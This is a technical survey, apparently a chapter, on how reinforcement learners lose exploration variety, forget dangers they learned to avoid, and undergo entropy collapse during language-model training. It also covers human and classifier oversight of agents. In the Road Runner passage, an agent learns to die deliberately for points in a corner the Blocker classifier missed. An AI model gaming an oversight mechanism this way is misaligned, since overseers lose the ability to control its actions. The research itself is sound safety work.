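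The effect is easiest to calculate when the input is simply the velocity of the state, dx/dt = u. Each draw has a variance of 16/3. If the controller draws a new value every Δ time units, the position after one time unit has a standard deviation of

√(16Δ/3)

which is 1.03 for Δ = 0.2, 0.52 for Δ = 0.05 and 0.23 for Δ = 0.01. The inputs are just as random in all three cases, but positive and negative values cancel before the state has moved far.

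Elamvazhuthi points out that this matters for system identification, because sampling faster does not restore the lost variety. It also matters for reinforcement learning, where many methods encourage exploration by rewarding policy entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are. In the limit of very fast decisions, only the average effect of the choices reaches the state, so two policies with very different entropies can produce the same path.

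One remedy is to increase the random inputs in proportion to 1/√Δ as the interval Δ shrinks. Their cumulative effect then persists, but the inputs eventually exceed the limits of any real actuator. A controller can instead draw a smooth input path at random within those limits, so that each push lasts long enough to move the plant. In reinforcement learning, a designer can reward variety in the states an agent visits rather than in its actions.

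Variety can also come from outside the agent, as it did for the greedy learners that Slivkins and colleagues studied in linear problems with a changing context. Judged by policy entropy, such a learner barely explores and the fast random controller explores widely, yet only the greedy learner's data are informative. The information matrix of the signals that reach the estimator correctly measures how informative the data are in both cases.

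## Do reinforcement learners forget dangers they have learned to avoid?

A reinforcement learner can forget a danger because it has learned to avoid it. As its policy improves, it reaches dangerous states less often, and they disappear from the recent data it trains on. Its estimates for those states can then drift until the dangerous action looks attractive again. Agents in simple games do return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid, but none of the main studies records all of these steps in one agent.

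### How a danger drops out of the data

The deep Q-network (DQN) is the clearest case. The network estimates the value Q(s, a), which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. It stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. A typical buffer holds a million steps, and once it is full, new steps replace the oldest.

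*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) found that in a version of the video game Pong, about one observation in 166 was dangerous at the start of training, and about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned. At those rates, a million-step buffer would hold about 6,000 dangerous steps early on and about 10 later. With batches of 32, the network would train on a dangerous step in roughly one update in six at first, and later in one update in 3,000. A buffer that never deleted anything would only delay this decline. After 100 million further safe steps, the original 6,000 dangerous steps would make up one in 17,000 of those stored.

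A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update on a safe state also shifts the estimates for states the agent no longer visits, including dangerous ones. Missing data would do no harm if the agent instead kept a separate table entry for every state, because the entry for a dangerous state would stay the same. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes an extreme form of this interference, which Schaul and colleagues reported in 2022 as policy churn, where a few updates change the agent's preferred action across a large part of the possible inputs. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) links churn in the value estimates to churn in the policy, and reports that reducing churn improved learning in a range of environments.

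A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty affects the network only through samples that contain it. An agent that never takes the dangerous action gets the same data whether the action is fatal or harmless, just as plants P and Q produced the same data at a gain of 0.7. But this agent once had data that distinguished the two possibilities and then lost it, as an estimator with a forgetting factor does.

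### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018, first circulated in 2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named the pattern after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. To demonstrate the problem, they built a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the player's position, but a player who passes either end falls off and the episode ends.

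The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy but, with further training, collapsed to moving right everywhere, which takes it from the middle of the hill to the edge in about 50 steps. A higher position earns more over almost the whole hill, so an agent that stays away from the edge collects data that fit the rule "always go right". In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the DQN's rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level instead of falling to zero.

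The remedy is a separate network, the fear model F(s), which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both. The danger buffer keeps everything, which is affordable because catastrophes are infrequent. The Q-network then minimises the squared error (y − Q(s, a))² with the target

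y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. The formula leaves out the usual discount on future reward.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee assumes an accurate fear model.

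On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, success depended on how early the warning came. With a small k, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The experimenters therefore raised k to 20. In the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest, the agents with fear scored higher than those without it. They also died less often in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to play. The penalty's benefit there was in helping the agent learn, not in preventing forgetting.

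These experiments show that DQNs return to catastrophes and that a permanent model of danger can stop them. The cause is less clear, because the paper does not track the contents of the buffer or the values near the edge. Lost data seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the ordinary DQN did no better when Lipton and colleagues made it sample catastrophic states more often. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the zone around a catastrophe. A sample of the catastrophe covers only the final step, which is little use if the mistake came 20 steps earlier.

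### A human who blocks the action

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent catastrophes altogether. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent moved its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong or shot its own barriers in Space Invaders. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human and took over for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well.

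For comparison, another agent received the same penalties, but nobody blocked its actions after the human phase. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate of catastrophes seemed to level off above zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted the catastrophic action. They varied whether it kept learning and whether it drew its actions at random from its policy or always took the most probable one:

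| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 |

While the agent was learning, removing the random draws increased the attempts more than sixfold, which suggests that random draws were not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts both with and without random draws. The experimenters also examined the policy of an ordinary agent that had already mastered Pong. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹, at which the agent would practically never try it, and 0.3, at which it soon would. Of the results in these studies, this one most resembles the drifting parameter in an adaptive controller.

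The sixfold increase may mean that random draws work as a weak form of probing. An occasional attempt at the catastrophic action brings a penalty, which pushes the action's probability back down before it has drifted far. Without such attempts, the drift can continue until the action becomes the agent's first choice. But the experiment doesn't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that an agent always taking its first choice will repeat a bad one every time.

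Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Their test shows that continued updates cause most of the attempts, but it doesn't show that a shortage of dangerous examples makes the updates harmful. A learning rate that was too high could also make the probability of an attempt fluctuate. Letting the agent keep learning while adding dangerous examples to its data would distinguish these explanations.

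The human overseer also runs short of dangerous examples as the agent improves. The Blocker for Pong needed about 120 labelled catastrophes. The human took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the danger, so that only one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, it would have taken about 110 days.

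The Blocker itself failed in a third game, Road Runner, for a different reason. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment, and after 16 million frames it learned to do so in a corner of the screen where an early Blocker did not recognise the danger. The Blocker had stopped learning by then, so it could not have forgotten anything. It had probably never been trained on suitable examples from that corner. After the experimenters corrected mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, the agent's death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

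### Replaying crashes

In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) saw a similar pattern in a simulated car that had to reach a target without hitting the walls or another moving vehicle. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience and limits how far each update can move the policy. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps, and they suspected that forgetting was the cause.

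To remedy this, they saved the starting state of every episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from those states. The value estimates changed noticeably and the car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

This is weak evidence against the forgetting explanation. Restarting an episode does not recreate the crash, because the other vehicle moves at random. Average reward also mixes crashes with failures to reach the target, so extra caution could reduce crashes but increase those failures. Some crashes may have been unrelated to memory, since the car's position readings contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a field one unit wide, and even a perfect policy might sometimes have hit the other vehicle.

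### Evidence from 2026

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tests part of the mechanism in another setting and shows how closely an agent's memory of a task can depend on the data in its replay buffer. Agents trained on four parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO forgot the first task soon after the switch to the second. Soft actor-critic, which had a replay buffer of one million steps, retained the first task until around step 1,250,000. The first task's share of the buffer fell from half at step 1,000,000, when the buffer filled, to a quarter at step 1,250,000. When the four tasks were mixed throughout training, the agents learned them about as well as when they trained on each task alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. However, the old data left the buffer in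 this study because the experimenters changed the task, whereas in the games it did so because of the agent's own success.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of success in language models. The training method has the model write several answers to each problem and compares their scores. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they provide no learning signal. With eight answers per problem, 99 per cent of sets provide a signal when the model succeeds half the time, but only 8 per cent do when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Problems the model has mastered therefore drop out of training, even though the dataset never changes.

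The experimenters collected the above-average answers from such a run and trained two copies of the original model on them, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best and final success rates on each problem. The original order led to more forgetting in all six settings. For one model on coding problems, the gap was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Replaying earlier successes during the ordered training reduced the gap in all six settings.

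This is good evidence that a learner's own progress can change its data enough to cause forgetting. But the models forgot how to solve problems they had solved before, which is easier to notice than forgetting a danger. The problems stay in the dataset, so a model that forgets how to solve one fails on it and usually gets a learning signal again, unless it can no longer produce any correct answer. A game agent that has learned to avoid a danger doesn't meet it again until its behavior has already drifted back.

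Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study safety rules directly in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one test, a robot arm must learn a series of tasks without knocking over a coffee mug. When the task changed, an arm trained with a safe-learning method called CPO briefly knocked the mug much more often, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. This also happened when an earlier task returned. They interpret this as forgetting the rule. The repeated spike supports that interpretation, but the arm also has to move differently after each switch, which can cause spills even if it has forgotten nothing.

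In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict whether a four-legged robot is about to fall. Falls become rare as the policy improves, so the predictor could forget them. To prevent this, the researchers keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and include a fixed share of them in every batch. The complete method, which also includes a filter that corrects the robot's actions, reduced catastrophic failures in simulation, but this result does not measure how much the separate buffer contributed.

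None of these four studies repeats the measurement that Saunders and colleagues made in Pong. There is good evidence that networks forget what drops out of their data, but the evidence that reinforcement learners forget dangers they have learned to avoid still comes mainly from the early game experiments.

### Failures that look similar

An agent can also get worse after long training because its network has lost the ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on successive sets of 100 small mazes. Agents that kept their old weights did worse on later sets than agents that started each set with new weights, even when all the mazes came from the same distribution. The decline was associated with larger weights and more dead units, which are neurons that no longer respond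 to any input. Methods that pull the weights back towards zero or towards their initial values helped.

The network's internal representation can also collapse. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) tracked the last hidden layer of PPO agents, counting the dimensions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs. The count declined in five of six Atari games, and performance collapsed in three of them. These outputs are the regressor for the final layer of weights, so a low count means that the final layer lacks excitation. In the extreme case, all the neurons were dead, and the agent chose its actions with the same nearly uniform probabilities in every state. Its policy entropy was high, so someone monitoring only entropy would have seen plenty of variety in its actions.

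Moalla and colleagues also explain why PPO's limit on policy changes fails to prevent this. The limit stops an update from pushing an action's probability too far in the state that produced the update. But if the features of state y are a positive multiple of those of state x, an update that makes an action more likely in x also makes it more likely in y, even when y has already reached its limit. More states affect each other in this way as the representation collapses. The agents in their experiments did not recover.

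PPO's performance can also decline more gradually. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, averaged over 30 runs on several simulated robot tasks, performance fell during long training while the weights grew and successive policies differed more and more. Keeping every weight within a fixed multiple of its initial range prevented the decline. The paper also warns that pulling all weights towards one point, as some remedies for lost plasticity do, can overwrite useful weights and so cause forgetting.

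Retraining an agent on new examples of the danger can help to separate these failures. An agent that has only forgotten the danger should relearn it quickly, and should still perform well in ordinary states. One that has lost plasticity will learn the examples slowly or not at all, and one whose representation has collapsed will perform badly in almost every state.

### Shrinking action variance

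Forgetting and lost plasticity may share a cause. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) studies PPO agents that draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training often shrinks σ as the agent becomes more certain, so its actions vary less.

The derivative of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is

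(a − μ)/σ²

Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the derivative is about 1/σ. The curvature is 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient grows about tenfold and the curvature grows a hundredfold. Grieco and colleagues prove lower bounds with this scaling for PPO's full objective, under conditions on the average gradients and curvature. A learning rate that was safe at the start can therefore become too large and make updates overshoot.

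They tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot whose ground friction changed at random every two million steps. Across 100 runs, ordinary PPO collapsed as σ shrank. When they forced σ to follow the path it takes under a successful remedy for lost plasticity, ordinary PPO earned a reward of around 4,000, about the same as the remedy. When they let σ shrink but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², PPO no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed only slightly above 2,000. Smaller steps may prevent overshooting without supplying the variety the agent needs to learn about the new friction.

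The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. After training, the experimenters locked one joint in simulation and let the policy adapt. Policies that began this stage with σ reset to 1 later scored an average of 0.045 over 50 target positions on the real arm, compared with −0.009 for the best policy trained without a reset. The experimenters tested only one trained policy per method on the arm.

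A shrinking σ could plausibly also make an agent forget dangers. It would keep the agent away from dangerous states, and the larger gradients would make the estimates for those states drift faster. Covariance wind-up has a similar effect in adaptive control, where a quiet period makes the next correction larger. But Grieco and colleagues leave the connection with forgetting to future work. A shrinking σ also can't explain every case, because a DQN has no σ and the agents of Moalla and colleagues collapsed with high entropy.

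### Is this bursting?

The studies meet the four conditions for Anderson's cycle to different degrees:

| Study | Learning continues | Data lose variety | Drift behind good performance | Failure brings repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | Shown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | Shown | Shown | Shown | Plausible |
| Ferguson and Law | Shown | Plausible | Not measured | Not measured |
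| Nolle and colleagues | Shown | Shown, through a change of task | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues, language models | Shown | Shown indirectly | Shown | Partly shown |
| Coursey and colleagues | Shown | Not measured | Plausible | Plausible |
| Moalla and colleagues | Shown | Shown inside the network | Shown | No recovery |
| Elsayed and colleagues | Shown | Not measured | Plausible | No recovery |
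| Grieco and colleagues, ordinary PPO | Shown | Shown | Not measured | No recovery |

Pong comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The probability of the catastrophic action rose and then fell again, as it would if each penalised attempt corrected the policy. However, Saunders and colleagues do not report whether the falls came just after the attempts, so the last condition is plausible but has not been shown.

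The missing measurement is a record of the network's predictions for a fixed set of dangerous states throughout training. An experimenter could save such states early on and regularly record the value and probability the network assigns to the dangerous action in each, along with the number of dangerous steps in the recent training data. If the agent is bursting, these estimates should drift as that number falls, while the score stays high, and should return sharply to their earlier values after the next catastrophe. To test the cause, the experimenter could copy the agent during a quiet period and give one copy dangerous examples and the other an equal number of ordinary ones. If only the copy given ordinary examples resumes the dangerous action, the cause is the lack of dangerous examples in its training data.

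*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) measured how a curiosity network, which gives an agent extra reward for unfamiliar scenes, responded to the scenes just before the agent died in a saved episode of the Atari game Jamesbond. The extra reward was lower after 60 million frames of training than after 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million, as if the scenes had become unfamiliar. The study followed only this one episode and did not connect the rise to the number of such scenes in the training data.

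### Stored dangers and stored data

A danger buffer resembles the stored data that gave Tsakalis the best results in adaptive control, but its guarantee is weaker. Tsakalis's stored measurements set firm limits on the estimate, whereas a replayed example only adjusts the network's weights slightly, and other examples in the same batch may adjust them in the opposite direction. The Blocker gives firmer protection because it acts directly on the agent's choices. Like projection, it depends on an accurate boundary for the safe region.

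Which examples the algorithm stores also matters. A crash shows that one state is bad, but the agent needs to know which states still let it avoid crashing. The most informative examples are therefore likely to be near the boundary between those states and the ones where a crash is unavoidable, on either side. This may be why fear models trained on both safe and dangerous states worked better than sampling catastrophes alone.

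Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples exaggerates the risk. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a particular state has a true risk of 1 per cent. A classifier that fits the balanced data perfectly multiplies the odds of danger by 999, so it outputs a risk of about 91 per cent. An agent that treats this as a real probability will be far too cautious unless the designer corrects for the sampling.

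Replay poses a further difficulty for methods such as PPO, which are designed to learn from what the current policy does, because old examples come from earlier policies. Coursey and colleagues added replay to PPO on a simulated running robot. This combination had the least forgetting of the eight methods they compared, but its reward was only about 505, against 2,079 for ordinary PPO. The robot also broke the speed limit less often than with ordinary PPO, largely because it had not learned to run well.

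Elastic weight consolidation avoids storing examples by remembering which weights mattered. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after an earlier task and Fᵢ is the Fisher information that the earlier data carried about it. In control terms this is leakage towards old values, but strong only where the old data were informative. In the parking tests of Nolle and colleagues, PPO's average drop in success on earlier tasks shrank only from 0.90 to 0.76 at best. Coursey and colleagues combined the method with a penalty for unsafe actions, which prevented the spikes in knocked mugs. But the arm then completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO.

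Stored dangers can also go out of date, as Tsakalis's stored measurements do when the plant changes. A danger buffer can keep a robot away from a staircase long after someone has installed a ramp. The robot then collects no new data there, so it can't learn from experience that the danger has gone.

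## What happens when reinforcement learning narrows a language model?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model's answers so alike that the model has little left to learn from. In the most common form of this training, the model learns by comparing several of its own attempts at the same problem. Variety among those attempts therefore serves the same purpose as excitation in an adaptive loop. Rewarding the successful attempts tends to reduce that variety, as several studies document in detail. Some training runs also fail suddenly, as bursting controllers do, but those failures come with a sharp rise in variety.

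### Comparing attempts at one problem

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. A right answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), expresses the comparison between attempts as a number. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

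Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58.

When all the attempts score alike, every advantage is zero, so mastered problems drop out of training, as in the study of forgetting by Shen and colleagues. For eight independent attempts with success rate p, the probability of this is

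p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts score alike |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The formula is symmetrical, so 92 per cent of groups also give no signal when the model solves a problem one per cent of the time. Larger groups help, but even with 64 attempts per group and a success rate of 99 per cent, more than half the groups give no signal.

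Developers can filter these groups out. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, found that a small model improved faster with this filtering because each batch then contained more useful comparisons. Filtering saves computation, but it provides no information about the problems it removes.

When all of a model's sampled answers to a problem earn the same reward, the group produces no update of its own, much like a dead zone in an adaptive controller. This is an advantage over uniform data in a controller without a dead zone, where noise keeps moving the estimate. But updates from other problems can still change the model's answers to that problem.

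### Why the attempts become more alike

For a language model, policy entropy is usually the average uncertainty about the next token. The uncertainty at each position is −Σ p·ln p, summed over all possible tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and large if many tokens are about equally likely.

Suppose the model picks token A 80 per cent of the time and token B 20 per cent of the time. For a certain step size, rewarding A once raises its probability by 0.64 percentage points. Rewarding B once lowers A's probability by 2.56 points, four times as much, because the update is larger for a less expected token. But the model picks A four times as often, so if A and B are equally likely to lead to a right answer, the two effects cancel on average.

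Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, prove a general version of this cancellation. For small updates, the effect on entropy depends on both the token and the score:

| | Token the model usually picks | Token the model rarely picks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt scores above average | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Attempt scores below average | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy falls when the model's usual choices are also the more successful ones, which is common in a model that already performs fairly well. The fall then sustains itself because the model picks rare tokens less often, so fewer successful attempts contain them and fewer updates can raise entropy again. Luo and colleagues also derive the reverse loop, in which rising entropy makes rare tokens more frequent and gives training more chances to reinforce them.

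Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested an approximation based on the same idea. It uses the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change training makes to the token's score inside the network. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of the 44 intervals between saved versions of their models.

### How far entropy falls

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that answers questions by searching, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the agent would have gone from picking the less likely one about once in 21 tokens to about once in 76. The agent's attempts grew similar, their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. Nothing crashed, so the run still looked healthy. The two entropy values come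 from the training log, but Verma interpolated the curve between them, so it's unclear whether the fall was steady or sudden.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The model's entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. The curve was almost the same whether they updated the model eight times or once from each batch of attempts.

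An obvious remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely when the model writes its attempts. The NVIDIA team found that this delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The reason may be that training can keep shrinking the small probabilities that a higher temperature raises. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 1.2 turns a one-in-100 option into about one in 47, and a one-in-10,000 option into about one in 2,200. A high temperature still helped. At 0.6, both the reward and the score on a mathematics competition deteriorated early in training. At 1.2, the reward started lower but eventually overtook the reward at 0.6.

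Another remedy gives the model a bonus for entropy. In Verma's next two versions of the search agent, a small bonus failed to stop entropy from falling, and a large one made the output incoherent. Verma argues that no fixed bonus can work for a whole run, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training.

Developers can also raise only the upper limit that GRPO places on each update, which lets rare but successful tokens gain probability faster. This postponed the fall in Verma's agent, and in *Scaling Up RL* it preserved entropy and gave the best validation score. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses this change, partly preserves entropy, and that methods which control entropy directly helped models learn a sequence of tasks.

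The most successful remedies use feedback. Xu and colleagues rescale the predicted entropy increases and decreases in each batch so that their totals match. If the decreases total 3 units and the increases total 1, the algorithm halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. Luo and colleagues instead set a target for entropy. When entropy is below the target, their algorithm gives more weight to rare tokens in successful attempts, and when entropy recovers, it returns to ordinary GRPO. They kept entropy near its target for more than 5,000 steps in models with 7 billion parameters and for more than 1,500 steps in models with 14 and 32 billion. They warn that a correction without feedback can make entropy grow uncontrollably, as Verma's large bonus did.

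### Rolling back after a collapse

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the collapse begin and then reverse it in *Long-MDR*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter research agent that works with text and images and can take up to 75 turns with its tools in one attempt. In a task this long, one early choice of what to search for can determine everything the agent sees afterwards, so a small loss of variety in its tokens can remove whole lines of research.

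Their detector triggers when, for several checks in a row, average entropy has fallen by at least a set amount over a recent window and the average score for answers has stayed almost constant. The second condition matters because entropy also falls when a model becomes rightly confident, but its score should then still be improving.

After detecting a collapse, the researchers restored the model and its optimiser from an earlier checkpoint, added a stronger entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Training resumed from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy recovered, and the agent scored higher than it had in the original run after step 20.

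The size of the benefit is uncertain. At step 25, the score on a browsing benchmark was 42.3 per cent with 75 turns of tool use allowed, but the reported score with 50 turns was 35.7 per cent. The restart also changed the learning rate and the bonus at the same time. Because the restart used older weights, it doesn't show whether the collapsed model could have recovered with more exploration or had also lost plasticity.

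### Which variety is lost?

A model can lose variety without losing anything useful. It might stop making a common mistake, or settle on one wording for a proof that it used to phrase in ten ways. Yu and colleagues separate such changes from the loss of whole solution types. They grouped valid solutions to each problem by their main strategy and calculated

effective number of strategies = e^H

where H is the entropy of the model's choice among strategies. Three strategies used equally often count as 3. If the model uses one 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each, they count as about 1.5.

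They trained models of three and seven billion parameters with GRPO and five related algorithms. The trained models kept between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent of their original effective number of strategies. Some results for the larger model show why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Training method | One answer correct | At least one of 64 answers correct | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
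| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet accuracy almost doubled. Only the third column shows a loss. In 64 tries, the trained model could not solve some problems that the original model could. EP-GRPO achieved slightly better accuracy than GTPO with no such loss, so learning doesn't require losing strategies.

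Entropy alone did not predict how the methods ranked by accuracy. Methods that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 tries, but this comparison covers only five or six methods at each size, with one training run each. It is stronger evidence for measuring solution types directly than for any particular training method.

### When entropy surges

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, with entropy rising sharply whenever a run collapsed. They trained two four-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on mathematics and on questions about text and tables. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down for at least ten. Collapse came between about step 160 and step 600, depending on the model and data.

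The experimenters then filtered out some updates, using an estimate of how much each token's update would change entropy. Removing the updates with the largest predicted increases kept training stable in all four combinations of model and data that they tested. Also removing those with the largest predicted decreases made training collapse earlier than in the unmodified runs, in one case at about step 250 instead of about step 500. Because the second filter removed even more updates, the first is unlikely to have worked merely by making training gentler. However, the experimenters deliberately chose settings that led to collapse, so the results don't show how common surges are.

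Entropy can fall or surge, depending on which choices the rewards favour. When the model's usual tokens lead to success, reinforcing them concentrates its choices and lowers entropy. Training makes those tokens less likely when they mostly lead to failure. According to *R³L* (2026), if there are too few successful attempts to reinforce, the probability taken from the usual tokens spreads across the rest of the vocabulary, and the model loses its structured behaviour. Luo and colleagues add that the opposing effects on entropy nearly cancel in a large batch of long answers, so a modest change in their balance can reverse the direction in which entropy moves.

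The same model could therefore narrow on problems it can solve, and its entropy could later surge on problems it can't. The narrowing could plausibly make the surge worse, because a model with fewer alternatives has fewer successes to reinforce when its usual answer fails. None of these studies tests whether an earlier fall in entropy causes a later surge. The filtering experiment offers some evidence against a simple version of this idea. If entropy-lowering updates were building up instability, removing them should have delayed the collapse, and it didn't. But those updates were also holding entropy down at the time, so the experiment can't rule out a slower effect. Verma's large bonus does connect a fall with a surge, but the surge was caused by the bonus, which was meant to correct the fall.

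### A mismatch between two policies

A rival explanation is that the policy generating the attempts differs from the policy being trained. Developers often make several updates from one batch, so by the last update the attempts come from an older version of the model. They may also use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

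Small differences compound over a long answer. If one program's probabilities are 0.1 per cent higher for every token, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7 times as high. With a difference of 1 per cent, the factor is about 21,000. GRPO corrects for the difference by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and limits the ratio's effect to keep updates from becoming too large. But an incorrect or limited ratio can still update the model in the wrong direction.

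Entropy can fall without this mismatch, since Xu and colleagues saw the same fall with only one update per batch. The mismatch could still contribute to surges, and YSS and colleagues had some in their runs because they made four updates per batch. They note that methods for reducing it improve stability in some settings but don't consistently prevent collapse, and that tighter limits on the ratio aren't always safer. Their filter shows that controlling entropy can prevent the collapse, whatever started it.

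An experiment could separate the explanations by training copies of one model with a single update per batch and the same software for generating and training, to remove the mismatch between the two. Half the copies would have their entropy held at a target from the start. If only the other half later surged, the earlier narrowing would be the likely cause. If neither half surged, the likely cause would be the mismatch.

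### Getting stuck rather than bursting

Training of this kind clearly meets the first two of the four conditions for Anderson's cycle, since the weights keep changing and success reduces the variety of the attempts. In most of these runs the problem set stays fixed, unlike in learning from live users, so the loss of variety comes mainly from the model.

The third condition, drift behind good performance, holds in part. GTPO showed that a model can lose solution types while its accuracy rises. Verma also found, in four failed runs with a different reward calculation, that the number of turns the search agent took became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning, though that threshold comes from these runs alone. Neither result shows a hidden error growing until it makes the model unstable.

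The comparison fails on the fourth condition. A burst gives an adaptive controller the data it was missing, but a collapsed language model may get no usable data. In one of the runs by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. The model's answers ran up to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. During this period most updates carried no signal from differences in reward, which the model needed to recover. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups of eight would contain only failures.

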